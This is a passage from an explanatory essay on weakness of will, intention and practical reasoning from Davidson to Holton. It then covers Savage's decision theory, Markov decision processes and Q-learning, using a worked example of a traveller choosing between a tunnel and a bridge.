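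Russell notes that Clarke, Thomas Reid and Kant also drew this distinction between moral and physical causes after Bramhall. Clarke uses it to separate judgement from action in kind, but he does not claim that the healthy man will ever act against his judgement. Collins could reasonably ask what else the judgement would need to do to count as a cause. If it explains the man's conduct and he never acts against it, calling the connection moral does not make it any weaker.

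### Davidson's three principles

In the twentieth century the argument shifted from what causes an action to what it is to judge that one ought to act. R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, thought that judgements such as "I ought to take the tunnel" are meant to guide conduct. To do that, a judgement must answer the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought only a command to oneself, such as "Let me take the tunnel", could answer it. Anyone who sincerely assents to such a command obeys it if she can. So if a person could take the tunnel now but doesn't, she never really judged that she ought to. Hare explained apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people, such as Medea when overcome by her passions, are psychologically unable to do what they judge best. Others say "ought" but mean only that most people would say they ought.

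J. L. Austin gave a counterexample to both explanations. At a college dinner the waiter offers an ice-cream bombe cut into one segment per diner, and Austin takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or lose control of himself. The opposite theory, that judgements about what is best have no special connection with action, is no more attractive. As Hare pointed out, acting against one's judgement would then be no odder than judging one stone to be the roundest on the beach and picking up another.

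In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson tries to keep the connection and still allow akrasia. He starts from three principles, each of which he finds hard to give up. They apply to the traveller as follows.

- P1: If she wants to take the tunnel more than she wants to take the bridge, and believes herself free to take either, then she will take the tunnel intentionally if she takes either intentionally.
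- P2: If she judges that it would be better to take the tunnel than the bridge, then she wants to take the tunnel more.
- P3: There are incontinent actions, in which someone intentionally does one thing, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

P1 and P2 imply that she never intentionally takes the bridge while judging the tunnel better, which seems to contradict P3. Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered", which appears in P3 but not in P2.

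Davidson argues that people do not reason about what to do from rules of the form "if one route is quicker, it is better". A traveller choosing between a quick tunnel and a scenic bridge could deduce from that rule that the tunnel is better, and from a similar rule about views that the bridge is better, which would be a contradiction. Instead, she first judges each route relative to a reason. The tunnel is *prima facie* better in light of its speed, and the bridge is *prima facie* better in light of its view. These judgements are compatible. She then weighs the reasons together and concludes that the tunnel is better in light of everything she thinks relevant. Davidson calls this the all-things-considered judgement. It is still relative to her reasons, so it differs from the unconditional, or *all-out*, judgement that the tunnel is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares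 it to the judgement of a detective who says that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard. He has considered all the evidence he has, but he has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

Suppose the traveller takes the bridge intentionally, believing that she could take the tunnel. It follows from P1 that she does not want to take the tunnel more, and then from P2 that she has not judged all-out that the tunnel is better. But she can still have judged it better all things considered, which is enough to make her action incontinent by Davidson's definition. She has in fact reached an all-out, or unconditional, judgement in favour of the bridge. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an unconditional judgement always follows from a conditional one. A rational agent draws it from the judgement that includes all her reasons, whereas the incontinent agent draws it from one that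 includes only some of them, such as the view.

According to Davidson, a person who takes the bridge despite judging it better to take the tunnel has broken the principle of continence, that people should perform the action they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons, but she has not contradicted herself. She has a reason for taking the bridge but, in her own view, none for taking it *instead of* the tunnel, so she cannot fully make sense of what she is doing.

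Ferrero, in his chapter *Intention*, shows how Davidson's later view in *Intending* (1978), that intentions are all-out judgements, protects this theory of akrasia. If the two were separate, someone could make the all-out judgement that the tunnel is better and yet, through weakness, intend to take the bridge. Treating them as the same thing rules this out. It also gave Davidson an account of intention for the future. Since the traveller's drive has not happened yet, her judgement cannot be about a particular drive. It is about any drive through the tunnel that fits what she expects the morning to be like, so she can intend to take the tunnel without thinking it desirable to drive into a flooded one.

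Davidson's theory thus puts a step between the judgement that concludes deliberation and the action, as the faculty account does. For Davidson, however, this step is a second judgement, and he does not posit a will to make it.

### Sam's wine and two bookshops

Many philosophers think that Davidson allowed too little akrasia. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend says that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have judged, all-out, that abstaining is better. Nothing suggests that he has only added up the evidence and has yet to draw a conclusion, like the detective. If so, P1 and P2 cannot both be true.

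Sarah Stroud and Larisa Svirsky caution, in a note to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that it is an overstatement to say Davidson ruled out a case like Sam's altogether, because he did not insist on the exact wording of P1 and P2. But a looser version of the principles would need to specify when wanting follows judgement and when it does not, and Davidson gives no such version.

Bratman raised a different difficulty in *Davidson's Theory of Intention* (1985). A man can stop at either of two bookshops on the way home, but not both, and he finds them equally attractive. He decides on one. If his intention is the judgement that stopping there is *better*, then he has no intention, because he doesn't think it better. If it is only the judgement that stopping there is desirable enough to act on, then he has made the same judgement about the other shop and must intend to visit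 both, which he knows is impossible. Neither judgement matches what he has decided. Deciding does give him a new reason to stop at the shop he chose, since changing his plan would be a nuisance, but he has that reason only after he has decided.

Some philosophers think the problem extends well beyond ties. Suppose a woman must choose between a career in law and one in music, and judges neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra hundred pounds a year in law would make law better, but she may well deny that it would. Ruth Chang concludes in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two such options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Others say that the options are incomparable, or that it is vague which is better. On any of these views, careful people will often have to decide important questions that their judgement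 leaves open, and it would be strange to describe them as breaking ties at random.

The bookshop and career cases seem to require only that intention is more than a ranking. Sam's case is evidence for a stronger claim, that intention can go against a ranking. Whether either kind of case requires a separate power is a further question.

### A separate power of choice

Wallace thinks Sam's case does require one. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001), he argues against Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who holds that to choose an action is to accept a principle, or "law", that gives one's reason for it. Wallace imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He need not think this best, or even good at all. Korsgaard worries that without a principle nothing would distinguish his choice from a force acting on him, because a person can fail to carry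 out a choice. Wallace replies that the plan to burn the books already gives him a standard he can fail to meet, for example by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen.

Wallace also compares choice with belief. Saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical, because believing something commits a person to its truth. There is no such paradox in saying "I ought to go back to work, but I am going to watch television", even when the speaker means every word. He concludes that deciding what would be best does not necessarily settle what a person is going to do.

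Wallace attributes the attraction of the worse option to desires and emotions, which give us thoughts that we do not accept as true. On the first warm day of term, a teacher may think how good it would be to go to the beach, without believing that the pleasure is any reason to miss his class. He can still choose to go. Wallace regards this kind of akrasia as a hazardous by-product of the power to choose.

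He admits that there are limits to choosing against one's own judgement. Someone who sincerely thinks he should spend next Saturday at the office would sound peculiar saying that he intends to stay at home and watch the game, because he would have to hope that he won't carry out his intention. The book-burner will probably stop if a football match on television catches his interest, since his anger will have faded by then. But a man who thinks he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum may keep trying even after he finds the first shop closed and the second sold out.

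If anger explains the burning and desire explains the trip to the beach, one may wonder what the power of choice adds. Alfred Mele explains akrasia without it. He holds that the strength of a person's desire can be out of proportion to how highly she values what she wants, for example because a reward looks close. Michael Stocker similarly thinks that mood, energy and interest come between evaluation and motivation. On this view, Sam drinks because he is depressed and the bottle is in front of him. But if his motivation is far enough out of line with his judgement, his drinking starts to look compulsive, and we can no longer say that he drinks freely.

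Wallace's better argument starts from the fact that people can be very clever in pursuing ends they disapprove of. A man who has set himself to buy rum against his own judgement, and who knows that only the third shop has any, is inconsistent if he neither drives there nor gives up the aim, whereas a man who merely feels like having rum can stay at home without inconsistency. So the requirement to take the necessary means must apply to something in the first man other than his desire or his judgement. This is a good argument that intention is a separate state, but it does not obviously show that the state comes from a distinct power. Bratman's theory, on which an intention is a commitment to a plan, would also explain the inconsistency.

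### Keeping intention evaluative

Others keep intention tied to evaluation and describe Sam's case differently. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), holds that when we want something, it appears good to us in some way, and that when we intend it, we judge it good without qualification. He explains weakness of will by differences in how people grasp a value. Someone can accept an expert's word that an argument is fallacious and still find it convincing whenever he reads it. Sam may know in the same indirect way that abstaining is better, while what is good about the wine is vivid to him. He does know that abstaining is better, but his knowledge does not take the form of the judgement that moves him to act.

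This describes some drinkers very well, but it is less convincing as an account of every case, because Sam may vividly remember his last hangover. The general danger for such views, according to the encyclopedia, is that they deny common experiences to save a theory. They do have one clear advantage. If intending is judging good, it is no mystery why deliberating leads to action at all, whereas anyone who separates intending from judging must explain why people so often do what they judge best.

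Tamar Schapiro argues that a weak-willed person gives up her role as deliberator rather than making a mistake in deliberating. An inclination engages an instinctive part of her, her "inner animal", before she has decided anything, and she lets that part take over. Schapiro therefore thinks the person does not use her will in the very case where Wallace sees the will as most independent. They would describe the traveller's turn towards the bridge in opposite ways, and it is hard to think of an observation of the traveller that would decide between them.

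Davidson and most of his critics assume that akrasia is irrational. Nomy Arpaly disagrees, because a person's judgement about what is best is just another belief and may be a bad one. Her example is Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and she has little talent for the subject, but she discounts all this whenever she reconsiders. If she leaves the programme on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the usual view reply that her reasoning is still at fault, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both may be right, since Arpaly is assessing what Emily did and the defenders are assessing how she came to do it. The example suggests that the ability to act against one's judgement, if people have it, is not always a defect.

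### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton thinks that weakness of will is a failure to stick to an intention, whatever the person judges to be best, and that philosophers have misapplied the phrase. The relevant intentions are *resolutions*, which people form in order to resist inclinations they expect to have later. For example, someone who knows she will feel lazy on Tuesday might resolve on Monday to run five miles the next day. She is weak-willed if she then decides not to run because she feels lazy, and it is unreasonable to give up the resolution, but not if she misses the run because she broke her leg that morning.

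The two failures can occur separately. Sam acts against his judgement whether or not he had resolved to stay sober. If the runner persuades herself on Tuesday that rest would do her more good, she acts as she now judges best but is still weak-willed by Holton's standard. Alison McIntyre uses this to criticise the idea that akrasia is the worst kind of practical irrationality. If it were, the runner could avoid the worst irrationality by talking herself out of her judgement. McIntyre thinks she would usually do better to stay clear-headed about her reasons, even if she gives in. Keeping a resolution isn't always rational either. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he drinks, his attempt to manage himself has failed, but holding out no matter what would be worse.

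Holton also claimed that his account captures what ordinary people mean by weakness of will, and that the idea of acting against one's judgement was a philosophers' invention. He later backed away from this in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May, which calls the claim rash. The paper still maintains that the two ideas are distinct, and suggests that people confuse them because they usually go together. Stroud and Svirsky (2025) record in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Mele had also questioned Holton's claim.

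The distinction holds even without that claim, and it bears on whether choice is separate from judgement. The runner's resolution would be useless if it changed whenever her opinion did, because she made it to guard against her opinion on Tuesday evening. If resolutions ever work, people must be able to stay settled on something while their judgement wavers. This is evidence that judgement and intention are separate, and because it does not require anyone to be irrational, it is harder to explain away than Sam's remarks about his wine.

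### What practical reasoning ends in

These disputes affect where practical reasoning is thought to end. Someone who thinks it ends in a judgement can say that Sam reasoned correctly about the wine and that whatever went wrong happened afterwards. This fits Wallace's view that a person who has reasoned about what is best must still choose. But it makes practical reasoning practical only in its subject matter, a complaint that Davidson himself made about reasoning that stops at conditional judgements.

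John Broome argues that practical reasoning ends in an intention. In one of his examples, a person intends to buy a boat, believes she must borrow money to do so, and reasons her way to an intention to borrow it. She can do this without judging that she *ought* to borrow the money. Broome holds that reasoning is a mental process and that an intention is as close to an action as such a process can get, because carrying out the intention also depends on things beyond the mind, such as a working body and a bank that agrees to lend. He adds that rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. Sam violates that requirement, so his attitudes are irrational even before he lifts the glass.

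Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Shape* (2018), defends Aristotle's view that the conclusion of practical reasoning can be an action. He starts from what the reasons support. The fact that the tunnel is quicker is first of all a reason for the traveller to take it, rather than a reason for her to be in a certain state of mind. To reason well is to respond in the way the considerations favour, which means believing something in theoretical reasoning and doing something in practical reasoning. There might even be reasons for an intention that are unrelated to the act. If someone offered the traveller a prize for intending tonight to take the tunnel, whatever she did tomorrow, the prize would be a reason to have the intention but not to take the tunnel.

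Broome can reply that the traveller may finish her reasoning tonight and drive tomorrow. Some followers of Anscombe answer that to intend an action is already to be under way with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that their theory vindicates the Aristotelian view that practical reasoning concludes in action, because a traveller who decides in the evening has then begun to act. But this answer is only as plausible as the claim that a woman asleep in bed is crossing a river, and it does not help with the traveller whose car won't start.

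If Dancy is right, Sam has stopped short of the conclusion of his reasoning, rather than reached it and then disobeyed it. He is like a student who accepts the premises of a proof but will not believe the theorem. If Broome is right, Sam has also stopped short, but one step earlier. In either case, a person who judges one thing best and does another has failed at reasoning itself, so we would not need to look for the fault in a separate faculty that takes over once reasoning ends.

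## Decision as a policy that maximises expected utility

The philosophers who argued about Sam's wine looked for something that connects a person's judgement with his action, such as a will, an all-out judgement or an intention. Decision theory mostly does without one. It starts from an agent's preferences among courses of action and shows that, if these are consistent enough, they match a ranking calculated from probabilities and values. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954.

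### States, consequences and acts

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, builds his theory from states, consequences and acts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision, and exactly one state is true. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One of his possible acts is to break the sixth egg into the bowl. Savage identifies this act with the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to the state in which the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs to the state in which it is rotten.

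The traveller's morning fits the same scheme once we assign values and probabilities. Going through the tunnel is worth 6 to her. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 if it is clear, with probability 0.6, and 0 if there is a jam. She can't tell which until she reaches a junction just before the bridge, where she can still turn off onto a diversion worth 4.

| Act | Bridge clear (0.6) | Bridge jammed (0.4) | Expected utility |
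|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bridge, never divert | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Bridge, divert if jammed | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Bridge, divert if clear | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Bridge, always divert | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best act in the table has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Without the diversion, the tunnel and the bridge would tie at 6.

Savage treats "bridge, divert if jammed" as a single decision in favour of a plan that covers every contingency, although it seems to involve one decision at home and another at the junction. In his omelette example, "break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, and breaking the egg into the bowl but going to a restaurant if that goes wrong is another. He deals with ignorance in a similar way, by adding states. If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette, there are four states instead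 of two.

### What Savage proved

The table starts from probabilities and values, whereas Savage derives both from preferences. He wanted to determine what a person prefers from their decisions between acts, not from their answers to introspective questions. He then laid down axioms that he thought a rational person's preferences should satisfy.

The first is that the person can rank all acts, with ties allowed, and that the ranking has no cycles. The second is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrates it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win an election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states do not affect which act is better. The traveller comparing "never divert" with "divert if there is a jam" can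 therefore ignore the column in which the bridge is clear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the remaining axioms. The value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. A person's choice of which of two events to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must prefer at least one act to another. Finally, if she strictly prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into parts so small that changing the consequence of either act in any one part, however good or bad the new consequence, would not change her preference.

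Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a probability function *P* and a utility function *u* such that she weakly prefers act *g* to act *f* exactly when *U*(*g*) is at least as large as *U*(*f*), where

*U*(*f*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Here *s* is a state, *f*(*s*) is the consequence of *f* in that state, and Σₛ means the sum over all states. There is only one such *P*. The utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. If we double each of the traveller's values and add 1, the tunnel is worth 13 and the best plan 16.2, but her ranking stays the same.

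Probabilities and utilities can be inferred from a person's preferences between bets. Suppose the traveller would rather stake a prize on the bridge being clear than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 59 red balls out of 100, but would switch to the urn if it held 61. Her probability for a clear bridge must then be about 0.6. If she is also indifferent between the tunnel and a bridge with no diversion, the tunnel's utility must lie six tenths of the way from that of a jammed bridge to that of a clear one, which is why its value is 6.

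A few choices do not determine a person's probabilities precisely. Even if we knew the traveller's utilities and saw her set off for the bridge, we could conclude only that her probability for a clear bridge was at least one third. To derive unique probabilities, Savage needs preferences among all functions from states to consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of these are acts that nobody could perform. For example, the traveller would have to rank an act that gives her a quick drive over a clear bridge in the state where the bridge is jammed.

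The theorem proves that suitable numbers exist, but not that the traveller has ever multiplied a probability by a value or that anything in her head corresponds to 0.6. Joyce (2009) explains in *Savage's Theory* that Savage wanted to justify maximising expected utility by deriving it from plausible claims about rational preference. He accepted that one could also use the axioms to predict behaviour, but thought them crude for that purpose. He mainly used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". If he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and had no difficulty reversing one of the preferences. A person can make this check regardless of how she formed her preferences.

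### The Markov decision process

Savage's table lists whole plans. A *Markov decision process* describes the same journey one step at a time, and it is the usual framework for programs that learn or plan sequences of actions. It has these parts:

- States *s*. A state here is the situation that the agent is in at a given moment, and not a complete description of the world as in Savage. The traveller may be at home, at the junction with a clear bridge ahead, at the junction with a jam ahead, or at her appointment.
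- Actions *a*, such as setting off for the tunnel or turning onto the diversion.
- Transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. "Markov" means that this depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.
- Rewards *r*(*s*, *a*), the immediate worth of taking action *a* in state *s*.
- A discount factor *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts *γ* times as much.

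To find the best policy *π* for such a process, we first calculate *V*\*(*s*), the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can obtain from state *s* onwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V*\*(*s*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σₛ′ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*\*(*s′*) ].

The expression in brackets, usually written *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), is the reward for taking action *a* now plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The symbol maxₐ means we take the largest value of this expression over all actions. As Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a state under an optimal policy equals the expected return for the best action from that state.

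We can solve the traveller's case by working backwards. Her journey is short, so we can set *γ* to 1. She receives the full worth of a route as a reward for her last decision.

- With a clear bridge ahead, going on is worth 10 and diverting 4, so *V*\* is 10.
- With a jam ahead, going on is worth 0 and diverting 4, so *V*\* is 4.
- At home, the tunnel is worth 6. Setting off for the bridge brings no immediate reward, and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 or to one worth 4 with probability 0.4, so it is worth 7.6.

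The policy takes the action with the highest *Q*\* in each state. At home she sets off for the bridge, and at the junction she goes on if the bridge is clear and diverts if it is not. This plan was also the best in Savage's table.

Some processes have no last step to work backwards from, because the agent can return to states it has left. The unknown values then appear on both sides of the equation. The fundamental theorem of the subject, as the lecture notes *MDP Basics* call it, is that only one value function satisfies the equation and that any policy that always takes the best action according to that function is optimal. If *γ* is less than 1, a program can find the function by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation, which brings the guess closer to the answer each time.

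### What becomes of judgement, choice and intention

In this framework, the traveller's judgement that the bridge is the better way to set off becomes a pair of value estimates, 7.6 and 6, and her choice becomes taking the larger. Scotus thought the will could hold back after such a judgement, but the framework includes no power that could do so. Someone who thinks that judging is already choosing will therefore find little to object to. When two values are equal, as they are for Buridan's ass, a program takes the first action on its list or picks one at random.

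Many programs do not always take the larger value. They draw an action at random and make the better ones more likely, commonly with the *softmax* rule:

*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*τ*) / Σ_b exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/*τ*).

Here exp is the exponential function, *b* runs over all available actions, and *τ* (tau) controls how random the choice is. When *τ* is very small, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, all actions become about equally likely. With *τ* at 1 and values of 7.6 and 6, the traveller would set off for the bridge about 83 per cent of the time.

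On roughly one morning in six, then, she would take the route she values less. This resembles akrasia only a little, because a random draw at each street corner would not make someone as persistent and resourceful as the man who went from shop to shop for rum against his own judgement. A designer includes the randomness because an agent must sometimes try other actions to find out what they are worth.

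The formalism has no variable for intention. Suppose the traveller is on her way to the junction and will divert if she finds a jam. The formalism represents this only as an entry in her policy that pairs "jam ahead" with "divert". The policy has a similar entry for every other state, including those she will never be in, and it would be odd to say that she intends all of these things. We could add a note to the state, such as "has decided on the bridge". But according to *MDP Basics*, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the present state and involves no randomness. So if the state already contains everything that affects what happens next, adding a record of past decisions can't raise the agent's expected reward.

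### Recomputing at the junction

When the traveller reaches the junction and finds a jam, she can stick to her plan or work out the best route again. If thinking takes her no time or effort and her preferences have not changed, it makes no difference which she does. At home she had already decided what to do about a jam ahead by comparing 0 with 4, and at the junction she would compare the same two numbers.

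The argument does not depend on these particular values. If recomputing at some state found a better continuation than the one in her plan, she could have included it from the start, and the plan's expected value would have risen by the improvement multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. Any plan that can be improved this way is not optimal. For example, replacing "never divert" with "divert if jammed" improves the outcome of a jam by 4, and a jam has a probability of 0.4, so the plan's expected value rises by 1.6, from 6 to 7.6.

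Savage reaches the same result without reference to time. He considers a person who will choose between two acts after learning whether some event has occurred. The person in effect has four plans, like the four rows for the bridge in the traveller's table. Savage shows that the best plan prescribes diverting in a jam exactly when the person prefers diverting given a jam. The sure-thing principle ensures this, because what would have happened on a clear bridge does not affect the comparison.

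Commitment therefore adds no expected utility. If the traveller programmed her car at breakfast to follow the plan and locked the controls, she could still expect 7.6. Locking them would leave her worse off if she learned something on the way that her model had left out, such as a burst water main on the diversion. It might help if working out a route took ten minutes, if the sight of the river changed what she wanted, or if other drivers kept clear of a car that they knew could not turn. The formalism excludes all of these cases. Ties are a minor exception, since a second calculation may pick a different action from several equally good ones, but she loses nothing by that as long as switching does not itself lower her utility.

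### Choosing a whole plan and choosing at each step

Savage knew that nobody can plan a whole life in advance. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, although he called that proverb preposterous if carried to extremes, because nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice, people apply the theory to what he called small worlds, which leave out most of what might happen. He could give no complete rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

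The difficulty comes from the number of plans. With one junction, the traveller has four plans that go by the bridge. With five junctions, if her turn at each can depend on all the traffic she has seen so far, she has 2⁶² plans to compare, more than four quintillion. If what lies ahead depends only on where she is and what the traffic is like there, the Bellman equation needs only ten comparisons, one for each junction when it is clear and one for each when it is jammed.

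Comparing whole plans imposes a slightly weaker standard than solving the Bellman equation for every state. Suppose the bridge were certain to be clear. "Bridge, divert if jammed" and "bridge, never divert" would then both be worth 10, and someone comparing whole plans could choose the second, although waiting in a jam would be foolish if one occurred. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample of this type, in which an optimal plan contains a foolish action in a state the agent reaches with probability zero. Someone who solves the Bellman equation for every state will avoid this mistake, because the equation requires the best action in each state.

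According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, early decision theorists believed that a sequence of decisions always reduces to one choice among contingency plans, but few people still hold this view. One reason is that a driver may rank her plans one way at home and rank what remains of them differently at the junction. Peter Hammond showed that this can't happen to an agent who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his result, only such an agent can plan to follow any path that looks best at the outset. Someone who violates the sure-thing principle may let the possibility of a clear bridge affect how she ranks her options in a jam, and may then rank them differently once she is in the jam. She would have to decide whether to follow her plan or her present preference, a conflict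 that an agent who satisfies the axioms doesn't face.

### Planned and learned policies

So far the traveller has computed her policy from a model, which consists of the transition probabilities and the rewards. An agent can also learn a policy without a model. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the agent keeps a stored value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. After each action it changes that value as follows:

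*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [ *r* + *γ* max_b *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ].

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. The brackets contain the difference between a new estimate of the action's value, based on the reward and the state it led to, and the old value. The learning rate *α* (alpha) sets how much of this difference the agent adds to the old value.

Suppose a commuter's stored value for setting off towards the bridge is 6, her stored values at the junction are already correct, and *α* is 0.1. If she finds the bridge clear, the stored value rises to 6 + 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 6.4. If she meets a jam the next day, it falls to 6.4 + 0.1 × (4 − 6.4) = 6.16. Over many trips it will hover around 7.6, although she never estimates the probability of a jam.

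Once she has learned these values, she only needs to look up the larger one. She does not deliberate at the time, and she may never have deliberated at all. Hobbes did not allow for action without any prior deliberation, since he traced even habitual acts back to earlier thought. A planner can also act without deliberating at the time, by working out the whole policy the night before and storing the answers.

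Planning and learning respond differently to change. Suppose roadworks end and the tunnel is now worth 8. A planner who hears this on the radio corrects one number and takes the tunnel that morning. The learner cannot use the announcement. If she always takes the route with the higher stored value, she will keep taking the bridge and never find out that the tunnel has improved. If she tries the tunnel occasionally, she will need 16 trips through it to raise its stored value from 6 to more than 7.6.

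The lecture slides *Dual Process Theory Contra Decision Theory* describe a similar distinction that psychologists make in people and animals. In a habitual process, a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and an action, and the strength of that link determines whether the action occurs next time. In a goal-directed process, the action depends on a belief that it will lead to an outcome and a desire for that outcome. According to the slides, if people have both processes, we are not justified in assuming that their actions maximise expected utility. This seems right about habits that persist after circumstances change, as when a commuter finds herself driving towards the bridge on her day off. Where conditions are stable, a habit may produce the same actions as a calculation would.

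### Whether utilities are real

Since such different processes can lead to the same choices, one can object that the theory describes only the consistency of choices and not their causes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

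Realists, who think that probabilities and utilities stand for an agent's actual beliefs and desires, can accept that the theorem alone does not prove this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that another formula might fit the same preferences and be closer to the agent's psychology. It replies that the agent's beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of why her preferences have this pattern. Holmes after the blow is a very strange case, and if people were often like him, we could not explain ordinary conduct by what they believe and want. Meacham and Weisberg answer that belief and desire have many effects besides preference. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Sam's wine is a further problem for realists, because an agent who maximises expected utility never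 acts against her own valuation.

Behaviourists about preference, who include many economists, think the objection describes what the theory is for. Saying that the traveller prefers the bridge means that she would take it if she had the choice, and her utilities are a convenient summary of many such facts. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this reading by arguing that choices arise in many ways, including from impulse, habit, duty and long reflection. A theory that does not specify the causes of choice can cover all of these, and researchers have applied it with some success to rats and pigeons.

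Thoma also argues that realists are wrong to claim that their explanations are the ordinary kind. We explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee. The preferences in a decision-theoretic model are far more specific, such as a preference for drinking coffee in the morning when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. People are unlikely to have an attitude to each of these detailed outcomes before they act. However, the behaviourist cannot avoid the mind entirely. Thoma grants that a model must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them, since otherwise a mere change of belief would look like an inconsistency.

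The better reading may depend on the purpose. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental reading is preferable for describing how people decide, but that normative decision theory needs the behavioural one. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes a more modest view of the normative use, in which analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance. This analogy may be convincing in some cases, but a different argument would be better where it is weak.

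With a program, one can check whether the realist's explanation is true by looking inside. If a planner and a learner both took the bridge every morning, an observer who saw only those trips would assign them the same utilities, but the realist's explanation would be true only of the planner. The observer could tell them apart by announcing that the tunnel had improved, because only the planner would switch. A behaviourist can accept this evidence too, as a difference in what the two programs would choose. The two readings disagree completely only about programs that would choose alike in every situation, such as one that calculates each answer when needed and one that looks up answers somebody else calculated beforehand.

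## Deliberation as a process inside decision theory

A traveller who maximises expected utility takes the bridge if she values it at 7.6 and the tunnel at 6. But deliberation takes time, and she may lean towards one route and then the other before she decides. An obvious way to describe this is to give her a probability for each of her options and let it change as she thinks. Savage's theory, however, gives probabilities only to states, not to acts. Some philosophers think this is right, because nobody can decide what to do while also estimating how likely she is to do it.

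### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

The main defenders of this view are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a traveller choosing between two routes must regard each as a serious possibility, so nothing she is certain of may rule either out. The strong thesis is that she should not assign a probability to taking either of them. Both theses concern only her current choice, so she may still estimate how likely her sister is to take a given route, or how likely she herself is to take it next week.

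Spohn's simplest argument is that probabilities for one's own choices would have no use. The traveller needs to know how likely a jam is and how much she would dislike it. Once she has ranked the routes, she takes the one she prefers, however likely she was to choose it.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that an agent's probabilities for her own choices might be harmless even if they are useless. If yesterday she gave herself a 70 per cent chance of taking the tunnel, and her evidence has not changed, it is hard to see why she must discard the estimate when she starts to deliberate. He also thinks these probabilities can be useful. If a route looks unattractive and she is unlikely to take it anyway, she can save time by not examining it closely.

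In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that if an agent may not assign probabilities to the options under deliberation, other events must go without probabilities too. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying either. He also finds it odd that onlookers may estimate what he will do when he may not, since he usually has better evidence than they have, including a slight inclination that only he can feel.

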